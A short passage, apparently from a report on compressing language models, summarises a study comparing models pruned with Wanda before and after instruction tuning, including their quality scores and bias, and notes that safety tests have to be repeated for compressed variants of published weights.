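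If the pruned model does worse, the developer can train it further. Xu and colleagues compared models pruned before being trained to follow instructions with models pruned afterwards. With Wanda at 50% sparsity, the models pruned before this training scored 5.25 out of 10 for answer quality, and those pruned after it scored 3.86. Unpruned models scored 5.93. But the models pruned before training tended to show more bias against social groups, so the developer would have to repeat the safety tests after the extra training.

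Developers who publish a model's weights cannot test every version that other people will make. They can test the most common kinds of compression, but anyone who prunes the model in another way has to repeat the tests.
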